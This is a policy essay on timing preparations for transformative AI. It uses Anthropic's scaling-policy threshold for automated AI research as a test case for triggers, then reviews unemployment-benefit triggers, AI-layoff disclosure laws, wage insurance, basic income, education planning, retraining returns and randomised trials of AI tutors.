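Sarma and colleagues recommend using concrete triggers to reassess plans, not to launch policies automatically. Besides software projects that last several weeks, they suggest the point at which AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August, about half that level, though leading work under supervision isn't quite the same as automating it. They also think comparing several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure, which is a good reason not to start an expensive policy because of a single reading.

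Reviews also have a weakness, since officials can always decide to wait for the next one. And they have to be frequent. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold between annual reviews, threefold between half-yearly ones and 1.8-fold between quarterly ones. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report set out a plan to publish such reports every three to six months, which is about the slowest schedule that makes sense at the current pace.

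Regular reports can reveal information that a trigger wouldn't. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

Anthropic's policy shows how hard it can be to keep a binding trigger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if its safety measures weren't ready before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but it applied equally well in 2023. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was dropping the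 commitment before the situation had arisen, because the situation now looked likely enough to prepare for.

A trigger written into law would be harder to change than a voluntary policy, but legislatures can still repeal it once it becomes expensive. It is probably best to have triggers automatically start cheap, reversible steps, including an immediate review, and to have officials decide on expensive policies at frequent reviews. Triggers for benefits or training places can work the same way.

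### Anthropic's threshold as a test case

Anthropic's policy also contains a trigger for the automation of AI research, and in 2026 the company's models came close enough to it to test how well such a trigger works. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, its models cross the threshold if the company determines that either of these is true:

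- The models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times as much.
- AI progress has undergone "dramatic acceleration", for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration requires it to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. The baselines are the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, is a substantial cause of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

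Twice the rate of progress means two years of progress in one. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

#### The readings

The first condition probably hasn't been met. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

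The second is much closer. In August Anthropic's estimate was still below twofold, but only slightly below in the private version of its report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

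On 5 November, METR said that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Cotra reported that in the same week, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on the policy and METR's evidence, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

#### Why the readings didn't settle it

All three had much the same evidence, although Cotra saw only the public part. They could still disagree because the confidence interval around METR's main measurement runs from well below the threshold of 2 to well above it, so no one could tell from it which side of 2 the true figure was on.

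The wording also leaves room for argument. Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, and a company that says it may imminently meet the threshold comes close to expecting one. The condition about causes is also easy to satisfy, since automation need only be a plausible and substantial cause, and even someone who puts AI's share of the acceleration below half could call it substantial. The last part is harder to satisfy, because nobody knows whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. On balance, Cotra's reading fits the text better than Anthropic's, but the text also leaves the decision to Anthropic.

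Anthropic also reworded its definition of the threshold in April, after readers pointed out that the language about doubling was unclear. The company said this didn't significantly change the substance, and the new text is more precise. But it published five versions of the policy between February and July, and a government that tied its plans to the threshold would have had to check each time whether the definition had changed.

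Outside checks were useful but slow. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR published its doubts about the July models almost four months after the date they concerned, and time horizons now double in about that time.

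Crossing the threshold would also change less than people might expect. Anthropic's main plans for that point are ambitious security projects, complete records of its critical AI development work, systematic tests of how its models behave, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. None of these is a pause, and Anthropic had started the security projects by April. An outsider who waits for Anthropic to announce the crossing could therefore miss the acceleration, and there would be no dramatic response to signal it.

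A lower threshold would have worked better as a warning. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, which would trigger less demanding measures. Had a government set its trigger at 1.5, the argument over whether the true figure was just above or below 2 wouldn't have mattered. Anthropic's published estimate had reached 1.5 about six weeks before METR's assessment came out. A lower trigger gives more false alarms, but a false alarm does little harm if it only starts a review and a few inexpensive preparations.

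## Preparing income support and help for displaced workers

Governments already tie some benefits to economic measurements. The United States has done so since 1970, and its experience shows that these triggers can work badly when legislators choose the wrong measurement.

### Extended unemployment benefits

Most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. When unemployment is high, a permanent programme called Extended Benefits adds 13 or 20 more. It uses two rates. The total unemployment rate comes from a household survey and counts everyone who is looking for work. The insured rate is the share of workers in covered jobs who are claiming regular benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* gives these conditions:

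| Condition in the state | Extra weeks | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Insured rate of at least 5%, and at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the past two years | 13 | All states |
| Insured rate of at least 6% | 13 | States that choose to |
| Total rate of at least 6.5%, and at least 110% of its level in the same period of either of the past two years | 13 | States that choose to |
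| Total rate of at least 8%, with the same comparison | 20 | States that choose to |

The extra benefits end if unemployment stays high but stops rising, because the rules compare the current rate with earlier years. Suppose a state's total rate jumps from 4% to 9% and stays there. Two years later, the rate is only 100% of its earlier level, so the state fails the condition even though unemployment has not fallen. After the 2007–09 recession, Congress temporarily let states look back three years to avoid this.

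The insured rate also leaves out people who have moved on to extended benefits. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) describes how this omission led Minnesota to stop paying extended benefits to about 25,000 people in late 2020. The official rate had fallen to 4.80%, just below the threshold, but the rate counting everyone on extensions was 7.41% and rising. The same omission ended benefits early in 33 states and territories.

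A trigger based on the total unemployment rate avoids this problem. *Extended Benefit Triggers*, a study for the Department of Labor, found that these triggers reach many more of the people who run out of regular benefits. Unemployment claims have also become a poor guide to job losses. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, claims have not risen with unemployment in 2026.

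The automatic programme has also been small. In the 2010 fiscal year it paid out $8.0 billion, while an emergency programme that Congress created paid $72.1 billion. But programmes that rely on Congress can lapse, and Bell and colleagues note that the emergency programme did so five times. In December 2020 a lapse of a few days in two pandemic programmes left about 185,000 Californians unable to claim until March.

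### Sahm's rule

The economist Claudia Sahm designed a trigger that reacts to a rise in unemployment instead of a high level. In Sahm (2019), in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, the government would send everyone a lump sum when

(average unemployment rate over the latest three months) − (lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.5 percentage points

If the lowest average unemployment rate was 4.0%, the payments would start at 4.5%. They would total about 0.7% of GDP and continue each year while unemployment stayed well above its starting level.

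On past data, the rule would have triggered early in every US recession since 1970. It also triggered in July 2024, but no recession followed. AEI, a free-market think tank, objected at the time that large anti-recession benefits would have started immediately under several Democratic bills. Sahm's proposed payments would have cost roughly $200 billion. She has called the rule "an empirical regularity", not a law of nature, according to an encyclopedia article on the *Sahm rule*.

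Deciding when to stop extended benefits is just as important as deciding when to start them. Because unemployment can fall when people give up looking for work, the Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* proposes reducing benefits only if the share of prime-age adults with a job has also risen.

### Short-time work

Under short-time work, a firm cuts its staff's hours instead of dismissing some of them, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany normally pays 60% of lost net wages, or 67% to parents, when at least a third of a firm's staff lose more than a tenth of their pay. Someone without children whose hours and pay fall by 40% keeps about 84% of their income (60% from the employer and 60% of the missing 40%). Each firm is assessed separately, so support can start without a national recession.

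German unemployment hardly rose in 2009 even though output fell by about 5%. Short-time work may not explain all of this, because firms also cut hours in other ways. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais got better evidence from Italy by comparing similar firms that the scheme's rules did and didn't cover. The scheme saved many jobs during the recession, but when a firm's troubles lasted, the scheme kept workers in unproductive firms and slowed their move to better ones. Short-time work could therefore help while firms reorganise around AI, but not if the work has permanently disappeared.

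### How these triggers would handle AI

Suppose young workers in exposed occupations are 3% of the labour force and their employment falls by 15%. National unemployment would rise by at most 0.03 × 0.15 = 0.45 percentage points, so Sahm's rule wouldn't trigger. The rise would reach 0.45 points only if the whole fall happened within a year and everyone affected kept looking for work. Those who stay at university or take jobs in shops don't count as unemployed.

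Gradual losses are even harder to detect. The 19% shortfall in young workers' employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records would add up to 0.57 points under the same assumptions, but it built up over three and a half years, or about 0.16 points a year. Unemployment could rise by 0.04 points every month for five years, from 4.5% to 6.9%, without triggering the rule, because it would never be more than 0.48 points above its level a year earlier.

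A fixed threshold of 5.5% would catch that rise after about two years. Fixed thresholds react late if unemployment starts very low. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz's draft bill would start "an automatic, whole of government response" after two consecutive quarters above 5.5%. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Senator Bennet, 2025) describes a bill that combines a fixed threshold with a trigger based on rising unemployment. A 5.5% rate or a rise that meets Sahm's rule would add 13 weeks to regular benefits, and higher rates would add more, up to 52 extra weeks at 8.5%. The bill would also remove the comparison with earlier years that can end benefits during a long slump.

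No unemployment trigger would detect people taking worse-paid jobs. If AI lowered the value of most office work and those workers moved into care or construction, unemployment could stay low while wages fell. Other measurements could catch some of what it misses:

| Trigger | What it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in an occupation | Losses concentrated in one kind of work | National surveys include few people in each occupation, and graduates who were never hired don't belong to one |
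| Number of young people hired | A slowdown before dismissals begin | Hiring also falls in ordinary recessions |
| Wages' share of national income | Income moving from workers to owners | It changes slowly, statisticians revise it, and it was falling before generative AI |
| Tax withheld from pay | A fall in total pay, including pay cuts | New tax laws change it, and large bonuses can hide losses lower down |

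In their presentation *Automatic Stabilizers*, Dynan and Elmendorf (2025) judge triggers by their speed, their conditions for starting and ending, and the availability of data. Tax withheld from pay is the fastest, since the US Treasury publishes the data daily. Hiring figures are useful for starting a review but too ambiguous to justify large payments. The wage share suits only slow decisions, such as whether to shift taxes from labour to capital.

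Paying extra benefits to workers in particular occupations is riskier than monitoring those occupations. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of radiologists, whom people once expected AI to replace. A subsidy for them would have gone to a group that didn't need it. Help based on job loss reaches whoever turns out to be affected.

### Asking firms whether AI was the reason

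Legislators could instead tie help to layoffs that employers attribute to AI. The firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 such job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). This is 21% of all the cuts it counted and 2.6 times the figure a year earlier, but only about 0.08% of the US labour force.

Official reports give a very different picture. Since 2025, New York has required employers to disclose in their layoff notices whether the layoffs are related to AI. No notice cited AI in the first year. The two sources cover different layoffs, but at least some of New York's very likely involved AI. Employers may be more willing to mention AI to investors than on a government form.

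California's new law requires more detail from workplaces with at least 75 staff that lay off 50 or more within 30 days, close or move far away. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the usual 60-day notice must list the number of jobs, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of system, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish quarterly totals. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January, while Giella gives July 2027. The law's text sets no later date, which suggests that January is correct.

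The law doesn't capture the slowdown in hiring of young workers, because firms don't file layoff notices for jobs they never advertised. An earlier version would have required notice when a firm permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI. The final version only calls for a state report on hiring, due by January 2028.

Other governments are also collecting data:

- Connecticut has required layoff notices to cover AI and other technological changes since October.
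- New York's legislature passed a bill requiring annual reports on AI's effects from firms with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner have proposed national reporting of AI-related layoffs.
- A California executive order requires a public dashboard built from unemployment insurance data, as Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption* (2026) describes.

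The dashboard is probably the most reliable of these because it doesn't ask employers to explain their motives. Reports that do ask are useful but would make poor triggers, because firms would blame something else if blaming AI led to a tax, and would blame AI more often if that gave departing staff better benefits. A House bill avoids that problem by linking a tax on AI companies to overall unemployment. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the tax would pay for jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. It would apply to the companies' revenue or to tokens, the small units of text that models process.

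### Which measures need which signal

Measures differ in how much evidence they need before they make sense:

| Measures | Signal that would justify them | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Faster payments, better data, wider coverage, benefits that follow workers between jobs | None, since they also help in ordinary recessions | One to several years |
| Longer benefits, wage insurance, short-time work | Rising unemployment, or job losses that spread beyond young workers | Weeks if the law and computer systems are ready, a year or more if not |
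| Basic income, public wealth funds, new taxes on capital or compute | Real wages and the wage share fall for several years while output grows | Years, or decades for a large fund |

Some of the first group are overdue. *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* (Casselman, 2026) reports that economists disagree about whether AI will cause widespread job losses but agree that the federal safety net isn't ready for them. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits partly because many states' computers couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's old wage. Regular benefits also generally exclude the self-employed and anyone without recent earnings, so a graduate who can't find a first job gets nothing. The 2025 bill would pay such people $250 a week for up to 26 weeks.

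In a 2023 article for the IMF, the economist Anton Korinek described three scenarios: AI raises productivity much as earlier technologies did, AGI arrives within about 20 years, or AGI arrives within five. He wants governments to prepare for all three and adjust as evidence shows which is happening. In a model he built with Donghyun Suh, automation can raise wages for a time because the tasks that only people can do become more valuable, but wages collapse when too few of those tasks remain. If the model is right, rising wages wouldn't show that workers were safe, and a government that waited for wages to fall would act late.

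In October 2025 Anthropic sorted policies by scenario. It favoured training grants and tax changes in almost any future. If disruption were moderate, it favoured help for displaced workers and possibly taxes on compute or tokens. If disruption were severe, it favoured national wealth funds or new taxes on consumption and business wealth. This order is sensible, though the first group also included faster permits for AI infrastructure, which would benefit Anthropic regardless of what happened to workers. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and a safety net that would expand automatically when measures of displacement passed set levels. The proposal depends on finding a measure that can separate AI's effects from those of an ordinary recession, or on deciding to expand support whatever the cause.

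In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced a bill that expands the 2025 bill. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that it would add up to 26 weeks of "transition wages" for people who retrain after technology displaces them. A separate draft would tax data-centre operators to help pay for assistance, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the AI industry pay for a new fund for workers. Wyden's bill has little chance of passing without Republican support. To award the transition wages, officials would also have to decide who lost a job to technology, which economists can't reliably do even with millions of payroll records.

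### What losing a job costs, and wage insurance

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) used Pennsylvania earnings records to follow people who left an employer during a mass layoff after at least six years there. Six years later, they still earned about 25% less than similar workers who had kept their jobs. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) applied the same approach to national records and measured losses over 20 years. Men who lost a stable job when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings, compared with 2.8 years when it was above 8%.

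Six months of unemployment benefits replace little of such a loss. AI could cause larger losses, because a worker whose whole occupation shrinks can't take the same skills to another firm. But these studies cover experienced workers, whereas AI's effects so far seem to fall on new ones. Canadian graduates who entered the job market in a recession initially earned about 9% less, and the gap closed within ten years as they moved to better employers (Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz, 2012). Today's graduates may not recover this way if those better jobs don't return.

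Wage insurance covers part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. A US programme for workers displaced by trade offered it to those aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than $50,000. It paid half of the gap between their old and new wages for two years, up to $10,000 in total. Someone who went from $48,000 to $36,000 would have received $6,000 in the first year and, because of the cap, $4,000 in the second.

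Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and they earned about 26% more over four years. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. The extra tax revenue and lower benefit payments covered the programme's cost.

This is strong evidence for using wage insurance when AI eliminates some jobs but leaves plenty of others. It applies less well to a permanent fall in the value of labour. Two years of payments would then only postpone the loss, and if many displaced people competed for the same jobs, those who returned to work sooner might take them from others.

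### If the value of labour falls for good

Basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The best US evidence on large payments comes from a trial that Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues published in 2024. They randomly chose 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. People in the $1,000 group were 2 percentage points less likely to work than those in the $50 group and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their own income, not counting the payments, fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the $50 group, or 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.

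The fall in work is a real loss today, but it would matter less if AI could do the same work cheaply. The trial is also a poor guide to permanent displacement because recipients knew the money would stop, and most people around them still had jobs. It also couldn't show what happens to prices, wages and taxes when everyone gets a payment. Alaska gives nearly every resident a permanent yearly dividend from its oil fund, typically $1,000 to $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it increased part-time work without reducing overall employment, but the dividend is too small to live on.

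The main difficulty in funding a basic income is its scale. Paying $12,000 a year to about 270 million US adults would cost $3.2 trillion, almost a tenth of GDP. A 10% tax on OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, roughly $100 billion a year, would raise about $37 per adult. Taxes on AI companies can't fund a basic income until AI is a far larger part of the economy. Taxing compute or tokens would also make useful applications more expensive, including those that help workers, whereas a tax on profits would fall mainly on those who had gained.

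A public wealth fund owns shares and other assets and pays the returns to citizens, so they gain as income moves from wages to capital. If the US put 1% of GDP a year into one and earned 5% above inflation, it would have about $4.2 trillion after ten years. Paying out 4% of that would give each adult about $630 a year. To be useful, a fund therefore has to start long before wages fall, even though the case for a large one depends on wages falling. A reasonable compromise would be to create a small fund now, with a rule that increases contributions as wages' share of national income falls. The country would still own the assets if AI never lowered wages.

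### The case for waiting

Past warnings about automation are the best reason for caution. In 1964 a group of prominent American academics and activists told President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income, and called for a guaranteed income. Unemployment then fell from about 5% to 3.5% in 1969. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Ten years later, unemployment was near its lowest level in half a century. A permanent basic income introduced after either warning would have been an expensive response to a problem that hadn't appeared.

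Discussing current evidence in Senate testimony, the economist Palagashvili also distinguishes automating tasks from eliminating jobs. But earlier technologies left people with a growing range of other work, and transformative AI might be able to do the new tasks as well. The historical record is therefore a weaker guide to its effects than to those of a gradual improvement in office software.

More generous benefits can also discourage work. Studies of German benefit rules suggest that each extra month of eligibility keeps people out of work for about three more days on average. That seems a modest drawback when the benefits prevent hardship, but the lost work would add up if benefits were permanently longer. In November 2026 the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026) proposed making claimants complete at least five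 job-search activities a week. That could speed up the return to work when jobs are available, but it could also push people in disappearing occupations to keep applying for jobs that no longer exist.

These objections are strongest against expensive permanent programmes and much weaker against passing a law now that lengthens benefits only when unemployment is high. Apart from preparation and false alarms, such a law would cost almost nothing until it was triggered, and states would have time to fix their computer systems first.

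## Preparing schools, universities and adult training

Education is the hardest preparation to time because it takes longer than the warning most signals give. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will leave at eighteen in 2039. Even the earliest signals might come only a few years before transformative AI, which would be too late to redesign thirteen years of schooling.

The table compares three commitments with two published forecasts for AI that could do almost all non-physical work, one from the LEAP panel and one from the AI Futures Project.

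| Commitment | Ends | Chance of arrival first, LEAP's median expert | Chance of arrival first, AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month course from January 2027 | Mid-2027 | No figure, but below 20% | No figure, but at most 35–65% |
| Three-year degree from autumn 2026 | Mid-2029 | No figure, but below 20% | At least 35–65% |
| School from 2026 | 2039 | About 20% | At least 35–65% |

The AI Futures Project's range is for arrival before 2028, so the chance it gives for arrival by 2039 must be higher, probably much higher. Toby Ord's forecast, for a somewhat different kind of AI, is between the two.

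The forecasts disagree more about whether transformative AI will arrive during the child's schooling than about whether it will arrive during their career. Even LEAP's figures imply a 60% chance that it arrives by 2065, when the child will be 44. A school that prepares children for forty years in one occupation is therefore unlikely to serve them well under either forecast.

Governments also need time to change what schools teach. England began a review of its curriculum in 2024, received the final report in November 2025 and plans to start teaching the new one in September 2028. A five-year-old who starts school then will leave in 2041. International bodies are no faster. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a framework for teaching AI literacy in mid-2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared (徐, 2026, *欧盟与经合组织发布中小学人工智能素养框架*).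 The OECD will first test 15-year-olds on the subject in 2029, as part of its international PISA assessments (OECD, *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy*).

So a ministry can't wait for a chosen signal before it changes the school curriculum. It can wait for one before changing short courses, for example by funding fewer places when employers stop hiring the people who complete them.

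### Comparing AI with human skills

The OECD hopes education ministries will use its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, creativity, social interaction and handling objects. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved (level 1) to every aspect of the human ability (level 5). To get a given rating, AI has to perform at that level reliably rather than occasionally. Where good tests don't exist, as for creativity, experts use their judgement.

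In the OECD's published ratings, AI is between levels 2 and 3 on every scale. GPT-4o, for example, reached level 3 for language, according to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*. But these ratings date from November 2024, and AI has improved a lot since. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026. Until a ministry has newer ratings, it should treat the published ones as a record of what AI could do then.

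In 2026 the OECD also compared the scales with the demands of different occupations. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the gap between AI's capabilities and the job's demands was smallest in office and administrative support, followed by production, food preparation and sales. It was larger in work that depends on judgement, social interaction or varied physical activity.

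The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* found that two early GPT models beat the average 15-year-old on PISA questions in reading and science, but not in mathematics. AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics, so that weakness didn't last long enough to guide schooling. In 2021, a group of computer scientists estimated, without running AI on the questions, that it could answer about 80% of the literacy questions and two-thirds of the numeracy questions in the OECD's adult-skills test. They expected it to be able to answer all of them by 2026.

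The OECD offers the indicators as a starting point for discussing which learning goals should change. It doesn't want schools to drop whatever AI can do, and notes that people may want to keep an ability for practical, cognitive or intrinsic reasons. This is sensible, but ministries still have to make the difficult decision about which goals to change, and a rating of AI at one moment is a weak basis for a curriculum that has to suit pupils who leave more than a decade later. The scales would probably work better as a prompt for reviews. For example, if AI moved up a level in social interaction, a ministry could reconsider the courses that assume people will keep that advantage.

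The OECD argues for strong basics plus the ability to apply them. In the 2025 PISA tests, almost two-thirds of students reached the expected level in computational problem solving, but OECD (2026) reports that only half did so while also having basic proficiency in reading, mathematics and science. These results don't show whether having both will be valuable in 2039. The fall in reading scores is more worrying because it includes declines in evaluating information and connecting several sources, which people need to do to check AI output.

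### Strategies for an unknown date

| Strategy | If AI can do most office work by about 2030 | If that happens around 2050 or never | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skills | Better than training for one job, though neither may pay much | Good | Studies of past careers |
| Later specialisation | Good, since students commit after seeing more | Good | A comparison of two countries |
| Shorter courses | Good, since students risk less time and money | Mixed, since some fields need depth | Argument only |
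| A right to return to study | Useful if there are still jobs to train for | Good | A trial with disappointing results |
| Education for purposes other than work | Good | Good, unless it crowds out job skills | Mostly opinion |

The best evidence for teaching general skills comes from Eric Hanushek and colleagues (2017), who compared general and vocational education in 11 countries. People with vocational education were more likely to have a job when young but less likely to have one later in life, presumably because their skills became outdated. Similarly, David Deming and Kadeem Noray (2020) found that the extra pay American graduates got from degrees in applied subjects such as computer science and engineering was high at first but fell by more than half within ten years.

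Neither result applies neatly to AI. General education has mostly led to office jobs, which are now the most exposed to AI, while electricians and plumbers, who have vocational training, look safer for now. "General" therefore has to mean able to learn a new field, rather than prepared for office work.

Some evidence for later specialisation comes from Ofer Malamud's comparison of England, where students choose a subject before university, with Scotland, where they study several first. English graduates were more likely to end up in an occupation unrelated to their degree, which suggests that early choices are often wrong even without AI. The argument for shorter courses is that someone who finishes in one year has less at stake than someone who finishes in three, but nobody has shown that the shorter course teaches enough.

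France already gives workers a personal training account, and England plans to let adults borrow, from January 2027, for the equivalent of four years of study over their working lives. But a right to study doesn't achieve much by itself. In a Swiss experiment, researchers sent training vouchers to about 2,400 randomly chosen adults. Fewer than one in five used them, and a year later the vouchers had no detectable effect on average earnings or employment. People with little education seemed to gain most but were the least likely to take part.

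If paid work becomes scarce, schools will still have to help people become citizens, parents and neighbours who can fill their own time. Of the strategies for education, this one depends least on when transformative AI arrives. It is less clear that schools can do it. Laws that kept Americans in school longer made them more likely to vote, but similar laws in Britain did not. No study can show what education does for people in a society that doesn't need their labour, so this part of the case is a value judgement.

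### Whether retraining works

Retraining can start much later than schooling, but results from past programmes vary a great deal.

The most successful adult training programmes train people for specific jobs in a growing industry, after screening applicants and talking to employers. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes in the US and found earnings gains of just over a tenth to more than a third. One of them, Year Up, gives young adults six months of training and a six-month internship. In a trial with about 2,500 people, those offered a place later earned roughly $7,500 a year more than the control group, and the gain lasted through seven years of follow-up. The programme cost about $28,000 per person. Project QUEST in Texas, which trained people mainly for health care, was still raising earnings by about $5,000 a year after nine years, in a trial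 with 410 people.

These programmes are small and choose their participants, so a government shouldn't expect the same results from training millions of displaced workers. In a much larger experiment with ordinary federal training, offering people money for courses, on top of help from an adviser, had no clear effect on earnings over 30 months.

American aid for workers displaced by trade is a closer parallel to aid for workers displaced by AI, because it was for people whose jobs had gone for good. It paid for training and extended their benefits while they trained. An official evaluation in 2012 matched participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants were still earning about $3,300 less in the fourth year. Benjamin Hyman (2018) got a much more favourable result by comparing workers whose applications went to more and less lenient officials. Which official handled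 a case was close to random, so this method is less likely to confuse the effect of the aid with differences between the workers. Workers who got aid because of a lenient official earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year, even without disruption from AI.

### If AI takes the new job too

Suppose a course costs C and raises earnings by G a year for as long as the new job exists, and each year AI has a chance q of eliminating that job. Ignoring interest and retirement, and counting only years the job survives, the gain lasts (1 − q)/q years on average. The course is worth taking if

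G × (1 − q)/q > C

Year Up's gain of $7,500 a year takes 3.7 years to repay its $28,000 cost. If q is 10%, the gain lasts nine years on average and the programme is well worth its cost. If q is 25%, the gain lasts three years on average and the programme loses money. The programme breaks even at about 21%. A hypothetical six-month course that costs $10,000 and adds $4,000 a year breaks even at about 29%, so cheap, short courses can still pay off when the risk is higher.

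The choice of job therefore matters as much as the quality of the course. Year Up trained many people for IT support, financial operations and customer service, which now look risky. Nursing looks safer, but if millions of office workers retrained as nurses or electricians, wages in those jobs would fall. And if Cotra is right that physical work will be automated within a year or two of remote work, even those jobs would barely repay a long course. Retraining is a good response to uneven automation, but under full automation people would need income more than a new certificate.

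Workers also differ in how easily they could change jobs. In January 2026, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre combined estimates of US workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job opportunities into a measure of how well they could cope with losing their job. Of the 37 million workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, about 26 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Lawyers and programmers, for example, often have savings and transferable skills. About 6 million workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, had high exposure and low capacity to adapt, and a large majority of them were women.

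The measure helps a government decide where to offer courses and advisers first. But it assumes that other jobs remain, and nobody has yet checked it against people who lost work to AI.

### Can AI tutors speed it up?

AI might shorten these lead times by helping people learn faster. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 give very different answers.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the most encouraging trial, which involved 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half of the classrooms used Google's AI tutor in two lessons a week for eight weeks, with teachers planning the lessons and students working in pairs. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. Google compares this with more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries, but progress there is slow,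 and the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students gained more, with an estimated gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for one equally far below.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed struggling students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Those with Khan Academy's practice software and its AI tutor gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what the software achieves without AI. Although the tutor was one click away, students messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The programme is still good value at about $15 per student a year, but the AI may have added nothing.

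The third trial seems to show harm, but differences between the instructors are a likelier explanation for its result. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly gave some of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland an AI assistant for their classes. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access than in other sections of the same course. But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant. If all the harm came through them, they would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations each (0.37/0.15), which is far too much for a tool that many of them opened only once. The trial also barely tested tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to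 guide students instead of simply answering. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university has put the assistant's wider release on hold.

A newer trial supports the idea that the benefits of AI in education depend on teachers. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, such as practice coaches and simulated clients. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. The instructors had volunteered and received technical support, so a university that required every lecturer to do this might see smaller gains.

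AI can also make students look as if they are learning when they aren't. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in which high-school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on an exam they took without it. A version that gave hints avoided the harm. Schools and training providers should therefore judge AI tutors by tests that students take without AI.

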